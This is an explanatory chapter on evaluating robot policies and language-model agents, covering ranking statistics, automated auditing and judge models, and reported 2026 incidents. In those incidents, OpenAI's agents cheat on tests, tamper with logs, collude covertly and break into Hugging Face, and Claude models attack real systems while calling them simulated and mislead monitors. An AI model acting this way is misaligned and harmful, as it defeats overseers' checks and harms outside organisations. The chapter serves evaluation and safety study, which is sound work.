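p(A beats B) = σ(θ_A − θ_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B)).

Suppose policy A wins 15 of 20 comparisons with B, and B wins 12 of 18 with C. The odds are 3 to 1 and 2 to 1, so the gaps in ability are ln 3 ≈ 1.10 and ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The gap between A and C is their sum, 1.79. The model therefore predicts that A would beat C with odds of 6 to 1, or 86% of the time, even though the two were never compared directly.

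This prediction assumes that a policy is equally able at everything. If A is good with drawers and C with towels, the winner depends on which task the evaluator happens to choose. Atreya and colleagues therefore add hidden categories of task. The probability that A solves a task in category t is

q_A = σ(θ_A + ψ_A,t − τ_t),

where τ_t is the difficulty of the category and ψ_A,t adjusts for how well A does in it. A wins when it succeeds and B fails, which has probability q_A(1 − q_B). The model averages this over the categories. If A succeeds 80% of the time and B 50%, A wins 40% of their comparisons, B wins 10%, and the other half don't separate them.

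The program infers the categories from the evaluators' preferences, since nobody labels them. With seven policies and the default of 60 categories, it has to estimate about 550 numbers. It discourages extreme values, but the adjustment for any one policy in any one category is probably still not worth interpreting.

### How well the pairs matched a full test

The evaluators made 612 pairwise comparisons. After each one, they also ran the other five policies on the same task, for a total of 4,284 runs. Atreya and colleagues ranked the policies by average progress over all these runs and used that ranking as the standard. The ranking from the pairwise comparisons matched the standard better than the ranking from a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks and 44 runs per policy. About 100 comparisons were enough for a good match, and accounting for task categories made the match closer.

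The pairs had an advantage, though, because the standard used the same tasks and included 1,224 runs from the pairs, while the conventional test used other tasks. So the experiment shows that comparing policies in pairs can replace running every policy on every task, but it is weaker evidence that the ranking would hold for tasks chosen by someone else.

A Bradley-Terry ranking also gives a complete order even when the data can't support one. In *AnyRank*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2026) reanalysed RoboArena data with a method that limits the chance of putting even one pair of policies in the wrong order to 10%. Seven policies form 21 pairs, so the simplest safe approach splits the 10% evenly and allows each pair only about a 0.5% chance of error, which takes many runs. Once AnyRank has decided a pair, it adds that pair's share of the 10% to the undecided pairs and directs new runs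 to the policies in them. This needed up to 50% fewer runs.

Even with 5,106 runs, AnyRank could not separate the top five policies, whose average progress ranged from 40% to 46%. It could only place them above the sixth, at 35%, and the seventh, at 5%. The Bradley-Terry model gave the same five a definite order, but that order changed as more data came in. An evaluator who publishes a ranking should therefore show which positions are effectively tied.

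AnyRank can also use simulated results to decide where to start. For the six best policies, a world model's predictions barely correlated with the real results (0.05). The poor predictions did not weaken the guarantee against wrong orderings, because only real runs count as evidence.

### RoboColosseum

*RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test, run between 17 September and 28 October 2026. Paid operators, up to 30 of them full-time, made 5,699 blind comparisons at 124 sites, each on a different task. The sites included homes, food courts and factories in Singapore, Malaysia and China. They used four types of robot: a low-cost arm (SO-101), a research arm (Franka), a pair of arms (Bimanual-YAM) and a walking humanoid (Unitree G1).

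The ranking model scores each policy's success separately. The probability that policy p succeeds at task t is σ(θ_p − β_t), where β_t is the task's difficulty. The model raises its estimate of the difficulty if both policies fail and lowers it if both succeed. This estimate starts from the operator's rating of difficulty, from 1 to 10. Operators submit this rating along with the results, so seeing two failures may lead them to rate a task as harder.

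Besides five vision-language-action models, the researchers tested three general language models with no extra training for the robots, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. In 901 comparisons between the two groups, the language models made 5.3 percentage points more progress on average. The blinding was probably weak, because a language model acts much more slowly. It has to contact its provider's server before every movement, so an operator could often have guessed which kind of system was running.

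A policy could rank high and still work poorly. MolmoAct2 came first among the five specialised policies in all six task categories, but it completed only 6% to 13% of its runs, depending on the category.

### Rankings that change with the robot

In a separate part of the study, Nguyen and colleagues trained the five specialised policies further on 20 tasks, five for each robot. For each task, every policy learned from the same 100 demonstrations and was then tested in 25 runs. The table gives average progress, with each policy's rank in brackets.

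| Policy | SO-101 | Franka | Bimanual-YAM | G1 humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 85.4% (2) | 91.2% (1) | 97.2% (1) | 16.3% (4) |
| GR00T N1.7 | 89.0% (1) | 56.4% (4) | 52.6% (4) | 22.7% (2) |
| MolmoAct2 | 71.8% (3) | 78.2% (2) | 72.1% (3) | 19.8% (3) |
| LingBot-VLA v2 | 55.2% (5) | 59.4% (3) | 48.3% (5) | 23.2% (1) |
| G0.5 | 58.8% (4) | 44.8% (5) | 89.1% (2) | 13.3% (5) |

Kendall's W measures how well several rankings agree, from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. The ranks in the five rows add up to 8, 11, 11, 14 and 16, with an average of 12. The squared differences from 12 add up to S = 38. With m = 4 robots and n = 5 policies,

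W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n)) = (12 × 38) / (16 × 120) ≈ 0.24.

Four unrelated rankings would give a W of 0.25 on average, so these results offer no evidence that a policy's rank on one robot predicts its rank on another. Five policies are too few to rule out a moderate link, though, and W rises to 0.51 when the humanoid is excluded. Each robot also had its own tasks, so the disagreement may come from the tasks rather than the robots.

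The order also changed after the extra training. On the Franka, π0.5 ranked last of the five in the blind comparisons and first after training, while G0.5 fell from second to fifth. Across the three robots used in both parts of the study, 13 of 30 pairs of policies kept their order, and chance would give about 15. The two parts used different tasks, starting versions and scoring, so the training may not explain all of the change. Even so, an evaluator should test the version that people will use, on the robot that will run it.

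### Progress without success

No policy completed any of the humanoid's tasks in 625 runs. All five policies therefore tied on success rate, but their average progress ranged from 13.3% to 23.2%.

Progress scores can show a developer where each policy gets stuck. In a task to close a laptop, MolmoAct2 got the lid at least nearly shut in 24 of 25 runs but closed it fully in only 7. G0.5 began to lower the lid in all 25 runs but got it halfway down only once.

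The scores also depend on how each task is divided into steps, because every step counts equally. Putting a plate in a rack has five steps, starting with walking forward. A humanoid that walked up to the counter and stopped would score 20%, not far below the best policy's overall average. The humanoid ranks in the table therefore depend on small differences in the early stages of tasks that every policy failed.

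### Choosing which pairs to compare

When each comparison takes an operator's time, it makes sense to concentrate on the pairs that are still in doubt. After an initial round, RoboColosseum chooses a pair with a probability proportional to

√(V/n) − √(V/(n + 1)),

where V is the estimated variance of the pair's result and n is the number of times the pair has met. This is roughly how much one more comparison would reduce the uncertainty. For two pairs with the same variance, one that has met 4 times is about 14 times as likely to be chosen as one that has met 25 times.

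With this method, 400 to 500 comparisons gave a ranking that agreed with the final one on about 90% of pairs, while choosing pairs evenly took about 1,000 comparisons to reach the same agreement. *Efficient Evaluation of Multi-Task Robot Policies With Active Experiment Selection* (Anwar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) also considers how much effort each trial takes, since changing the task means rearranging objects or even switching robots.

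The 90% refers to agreement with the study's own final ranking, which may be unreliable. Nguyen and colleagues checked this by repeatedly splitting the sites into two halves and ranking the policies separately in each. The two rankings agreed on about 85% of pairs for the Franka and the Bimanual-YAM, but on only 59% for the SO-101, where chance would give 50%. Choosing pairs well saves time, but it can't correct for disagreement between sites. It also means fewer runs for a policy whose rank is already clear, even if nobody has established whether that policy is safe.

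### Automating the trials

AutoEval, Zhou and colleagues' system, automates most of the operator's work. One network classifies each run as a success or failure from the final camera image. A second policy, trained on about 100 demonstrations, puts the objects back. The system also keeps the arm within a safe area, restarts failed motors and alerts a person when needed. Setting up a new task takes one to three hours of human work.

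In 24 hours, one robot completed about 850 runs and needed help three times. Across five tasks, the success rates had an average correlation of 0.942 with those from tests run by people. When Zhou and colleagues examined 50 runs more closely, they found three that the system had wrongly counted as successes, mainly because it had failed to reset the scene.

AutoEval excludes runs in which a motor fails from the success rate and repeats them. Many of these failures happened because the policy had driven the arm hard into its surroundings. Excluding these runs is reasonable for measuring skill, but a safety evaluator would want to see them. AutoEval's reports list motor restarts separately, so the evaluator should check them as well as the success rate. AutoEval also can't yet vary the lighting, camera angle or clutter in a controlled way, so it provides many repetitions of a few situations.

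### Better does not mean safe

A blind comparison shows which of two policies did better, but both may be dangerous. Evaluators in RoboArena often preferred a policy because it moved quickly or confidently, and such a policy may be less careful around people. The 612 comparisons also gave each policy only about 175 runs, which is too few to rule out rare accidents. Even if none of those runs had caused harm, the 3/n rule would only put the rate of harmful runs below about 1.7%.

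Both projects protect their robots in ways that keep dangerous behaviour from showing in the rankings. Before a policy joins RoboArena, a trained evaluator tries it, ready to intervene, and only policies that pass go on to the other sites. In RoboColosseum, operators stop any run that could cause damage and score it zero, the same score a robot gets if it never moves. LingBot-VLA v2 scored 0% over 25 runs at putting a marker in a holder. It also scored 0% at putting a cup in a drawer, but operators ended that test after one run for safety. An evaluator should count safety stops separately and find out what caused each one.

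Letting evaluators choose their own tasks turns up problems that a fixed list might miss. In one RoboArena test, an evaluator told the robot to "do absolutely nothing", and it moved anyway. But the coverage measures for planned tests require a list of what could have been tested, which free choice does not provide. RoboColosseum's operators also have to pick feasible tasks using objects at hand, so tests with hazards such as hot pans or nearby toddlers are probably rare.

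A domain expert can help find such gaps. Nguyen and colleagues used a language model to sort the tasks into six categories, such as stacking and opening, and marked those where a policy had fewer than ten runs. Someone who works in a care home could add categories such as "a person within reach" or "a full cup of hot tea". The evaluator could then label the existing tasks with these categories and set up tests for any category that has none, using a dummy in place of the person.

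## Testing language-model agents trained with reinforcement learning

A language-model agent is a language model connected to tools. The model writes a message or a command, a program runs the command and returns the result, and the model then writes the next one. These agents can control robots, but they more often work on computers, where they write software, answer customers or keep a company's accounts. Developers first train the model to predict text, then use reinforcement learning on tasks whose results they can score, for example by rewarding the model when its code passes a set of checks.

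Suppose a company tells an agent to pay the invoices due this week. The agent lists the invoices, opens each one, checks the bank balance and makes the payments. Each message or command is an action, and the agent chooses it from the whole history so far,

hₜ = (x, a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁),

where x is the instructions, a₁ is the first action and o₁ is the result that came back. The policy gives a probability π(aₜ | hₜ) to every possible next action. Models write in tokens, which are short words or parts of words, so the probability of an action is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

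Testers usually treat this history as the state, but strictly it is an observation, because it can leave out facts, such as a colleague having already paid an invoice by phone.

### What changes for the tester

Kang and colleagues could describe a driving test with 66 numbers, but an agent's configuration consists of instructions, documents, tools and permissions, most of which are text. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens could receive 10⁵⁰⁰ different instructions of 100 tokens, about the length of a short paragraph. Most would be nonsense, but nobody could list all the sensible ones.

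Text also has no natural measure of distance, so methods that spread tests evenly over a range can't be applied directly. "Pay the invoices due this week" and "Pay the invoices due this week, whatever it takes" differ by only three words, but the second might lead an agent to bypass a payment limit. An accountant can still list features that matter, such as a duplicate invoice, a supplier with new bank details or a balance too low to pay everyone, and the tester can check that every pair of features occurs together in some test. These tests may still miss failures that depend on features the accountant didn't list.

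Because the agent's history is text, it is easier for a tester to stop a run at any step, change a line of the history and let the agent continue from there many times. This can show which piece of information led to a decision, provided that the tester also restores or simulates everything the agent can affect, such as a bank account.

Episodes can be very long. In September 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an assessment of runs that each lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. By the 3/n rule, showing that an agent fails in fewer than 1% of such runs would take about 300 runs without a failure, or 3,000 to 10,200 hours. A developer can run hundreds of copies at once, but someone still has to check what happened in each, and the harmful step may be one command among thousands.

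### When an agent mistakes a test for real use, or the reverse

Language models learn from text that includes much about how people test language models, and an agent may behave differently when a task looks like a test. Suppose an agent hides a mistaken payment 10% of the time when it treats the task as real and 1% of the time when it treats it as a test. If it recognises 90% of the evaluator's tests, the evaluator will measure a rate of 1.9%. If it mistakes 5% of real tasks for tests, the rate in real use will be about 9.6%, about five times the measured rate.

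Tests can also make an agent look worse than it is. An agent may be more reckless when it takes a situation for a simulation, where nobody would be harmed. The tests would not exaggerate its recklessness, however, if it also mistook real situations for simulations, as seems to have happened in the incidents that Anthropic assessed.

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, so an evaluator can search it for remarks about being tested. Finding none is only weak evidence that the model didn't suspect a test, because models don't always write down everything that affects their decisions. A better check is to run the same task in more and less realistic versions. If the failure rate differs between versions, it depends on how realistic the task looks, and the evaluator can't assume that either rate matches the one in actual use.

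### Automated auditing

Writing realistic tests by hand is slow, so developers have other language models do much of it. One tool for this is Petri, which Anthropic released as open source in October 2025.

1. A person describes a situation to explore in a sentence or two, for example, "See whether the accounts agent hides a mistaken payment from its manager."
2. A second model, the auditor, invents the details, including the company, the agent's instructions and the tools it can use.
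3. The auditor plays the user and also makes up the result of every command. If the agent asks for the bank balance, the auditor writes one, so no money moves.
4. If the conversation leads nowhere, the auditor returns to an earlier point and tries something else.
5. A third model, the judge, reads the transcript and scores it for traits such as deception.
6. People read a sample of the transcripts, usually starting with the worst scores.

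Like fuzzing, this method searches for failures, so the share of bad transcripts is not a failure rate and can't be used for forecasts like those of Jones and colleagues.

The judge is the oracle here, and it can be wrong. In December 2025, Anthropic released Bloom, a related tool that generates many scenarios for one chosen behaviour. For the release, Anthropic's researchers scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models using Spearman's correlation, which measures how similarly two sets of scores rank the same items. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, reached 0.86, and the next best reached 0.75.

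A correlation of 0.86 is high, but with 40 transcripts the true figure could plausibly be from about 0.7 to 0.9. The correlation also measures only how well the judge ranks the transcripts. A judge that scored every transcript two points too high would have the same correlation, but it would report too many failures if a score of 7 or higher out of 10 counted as a failure. An evaluator should therefore choose the threshold by comparing the judge's scores with those of people who know the task.

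Reading only the worst-scoring transcripts reveals false alarms but not misses. Suppose the judge flags 200 of 10,000 transcripts. An accountant who reads those 200 learns how many are real failures, but has to read some of the other 9,800 to look for failures the judge missed. If 300 of these, picked at random, contain no failure, the 3/n rule puts the failure rate among the unflagged transcripts below 1%, so up to 98 of them could still contain failures.

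Long runs are probably harder to judge than short conversations, because the agent's reasoning fills much of the transcript. Anthropic tested new monitors that read this reasoning, using its own incidents as test cases, and found that they would have missed the most serious one. The monitor judged that no real harm was occurring because the agent had kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. Using two judges, only one of which sees the agent's reasoning, might catch such cases, though the other would lack useful evidence about intent.

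### Experts' own tasks

Experts can also test agents on tasks from the experts' own jobs. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), staff at Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, gave six recent models such tasks and graded the results by hand against the standard they expect of employees. No model met that standard on any task.

Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores, but Astra averaged 65% in the hand grading, 17 points below Fable. Two Claude models analysed a data centre at the level of a contractor. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and struggle to pick out the key findings.

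A fixed benchmark rarely exposes such weaknesses, because a program must be able to check the answers. Someone has to decide in advance what the question is and what counts as a solution, and those decisions are a large part of a researcher's job. Similarly, an accountant knows that correct accounts can still be useless if the one figure the bank asked about is hard to find. Experts' unpublished tasks are also less likely to have appeared in a model's training data.

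The models rated their own output above better work by people. An evaluator who used a judge model instead of Epoch's staff might therefore have recorded higher grades and missed the problem.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests agents on 240 real freelance projects in fields such as design, animation and data analysis. Each project includes the work that the client paid for. An agent gets the same brief and files as the freelancer, and people judge whether a reasonable client would find its work at least as good as the freelancer's.

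| Agent or model | Projects at least as good as the freelancer's |
|---|---|
| Best agent, October 2025 | 2.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | about 21% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, at high effort | 41.3% |

The last three scores come from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). With 240 projects, the margin of error on 41.3% is about 6 percentage points, far smaller than the rise since 2025.

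Fable's score is compatible with Epoch's finding that no model met its standard on any task, because the two tests used different criteria. The index measures whether the agent matched one freelancer on a self-contained project, while Epoch's staff judged whether they would accept the work from a colleague. Neither test measures how much harm the failed attempts would do, and a payment to the wrong account would do more harm than a bad animation.

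This kind of grading takes a lot of expert time. If an accountant grades six agents on 20 jobs from last quarter and spends two hours grading each result, the work takes 240 hours, or about six weeks of full-time work. Twenty jobs is a small sample, and the grades reflect only one person's standard. The precautions for other expert reviews also apply here, such as mixing in colleagues' work without labels. If the accountant publishes the jobs, they are no longer reliable for later tests, because developers may train on them.

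### METR's study of OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, was allowed to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines what the agents did and the reasons they wrote down. The three investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days.

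About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. According to Greenblatt (2026), who works at Redwood Research, the agents had found a way to cheat on every task in the test within four hours. They then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept their cheating, and tried to tamper with logs. Their main motive seemed to be to learn how the test was scored rather than to steal the answers.

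Most of the statistics used in testing assume that runs are independent, but 1,200 runs are not 1,200 independent trials if agents can pass information to one another. A judge that reads one transcript at a time may also miss a plan spread over hundreds. An evaluator needs to see which runs shared a network, a file store or anything else they could write to.

The terms of access limited what the investigators could learn. OpenAI chose the period they examined, 7 to 13 July, and at first planned for two days on site. It invited them back twice after they found gaps in the data. It had also shut down the main model involved, so they could not run it again under changed conditions. A transcript can show the reason an agent gave for an action, but without such experiments it is hard to tell whether that reason affected what the agent did.

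The three investigators also had far too much text to read themselves, so they relied largely on one of OpenAI's own models, which had played a small part in the incident. OpenAI paid for the computing, worth about $400,000 at list prices. In one case, the model described a deceptive act without making clear that it was malicious. When the investigators asked a second copy to check, it suggested the first might have overstated the problem. They saw no sign that either copy was lying, but an evaluator would do better to use models from several developers and read the most important passages in full.

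OpenAI could remove material from the report, but the investigators stated that nothing removed was important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. According to The Decoder, METR had already called for companies to log such incidents and let independent researchers study the most serious ones, including how training had produced the agents' motives. The investigators had little chance of learning how training had done so in six days without the main model.

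### Anthropic's assessment of its own models

The Claude incidents also happened during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described the test environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected, and they gained access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), described three incidents and attributed them mainly to operational failures, because the models had kept writing that everything they saw was simulated.

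The September assessment withdrew that explanation. By then, Anthropic's researchers had rerun the models from different points in the transcripts, changed the evidence they were shown, questioned them afterwards and studied their internal activity. The researchers concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing, and had pursued the task recklessly.

| Model | In the incident | In the reruns |
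|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Kept writing that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it was not | Mostly carried on when the evidence was clearer, and stopped only when it was unambiguous |
| Internal research model | Decided that the internet was a replica, later realised that it was real, and stopped | Usually carried on |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Recognised a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise | Went ahead significantly less often when clues showed that nobody had authorised it |

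In its transcript, the internal model corrected itself, but the reruns suggest that this was partly luck, which someone reading only the transcript would have missed. Mythos 5's written reasoning was misleading in a different way. Separate copies of the model were much more likely to recognise a real system when Anthropic showed them the same evidence one piece at a time. The model could evidently interpret the evidence correctly, so making the simulation more obviously real or unreal might not have fixed the problem.

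The incidents were hard to find. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, made up of six runs. Someone who read 1,000 of the transcripts at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six. The search also missed some transcripts, and Anthropic discovered a fourth incident only while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. A person spending a minute on each would have needed about 77 working years. The review found nothing else as serious, but a misleading transcript could have misled Claude, as the agent's reasoning had misled the monitor.

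Anthropic's audits before release had not revealed misbehaviour this severe. Its researchers had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. METR's report similarly estimated that 30% to 40% of the target programs in OpenAI's test were impossible to attack in the intended way. Unsolvable tests can be among the most useful because they show what the policy does when it can't succeed by permitted means, though they don't measure an agent's skill. The accountant could include an invoice that the agent has no authority to pay and see whether it reports the problem or finds a way to pay anyway.

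Anthropic has since built such a test. In it, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%. The newer models acted harmfully only after writing that the situation was simulated, which this time was true. Nobody knows how often they would do the same on a real network, and Anthropic is cautious about drawing conclusions from the 30% figure.

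METR is now investigating these incidents too, on better terms than it had at OpenAI. Its agreement with Anthropic runs for eight weeks, can be extended, and covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. It also lets employees share confidential information with the investigators. The assessment does not cover a separate incident during testing by the UK government's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains.

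### External auditors

Both companies gave METR access voluntarily and chose the terms. More outside reviews should follow from an accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: each company sets up controls on its models, an internal team checks that they work, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses them, and a board committee oversees the results. The accord creates no legal requirements.

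In December, the companies agreed on dates, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists.

| Date | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

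The auditors have no deadline, and the published commitments don't entitle them to transcripts, a copy of the model for experiments, interviews with staff or any minimum amount of time. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that the accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a firm that sells such audits and would benefit from stricter rules, but the accord does have these gaps. A company could keep the commitment with either a thorough investigation or a short review of documents.

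It is also unclear what the auditors will examine. The accord calls for them to assess whether a company's controls work, while the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* has them "monitor model safety". An auditor could confirm that a company runs a monitor on every transcript and has staff to answer its alerts, but miss that an agent's reasoning can persuade the monitor not to raise an alert. To check for this, the auditor would need to plant failures and have permission to rerun the model.

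An auditor negotiating a contract could start from METR's agreement with Anthropic and add the right to rerun the models involved, choose which tests and dates to examine, and publish unfavourable findings. An audit that takes months may describe a policy that the company has already replaced. For example, Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 by the time it published its assessment of Mythos 5.
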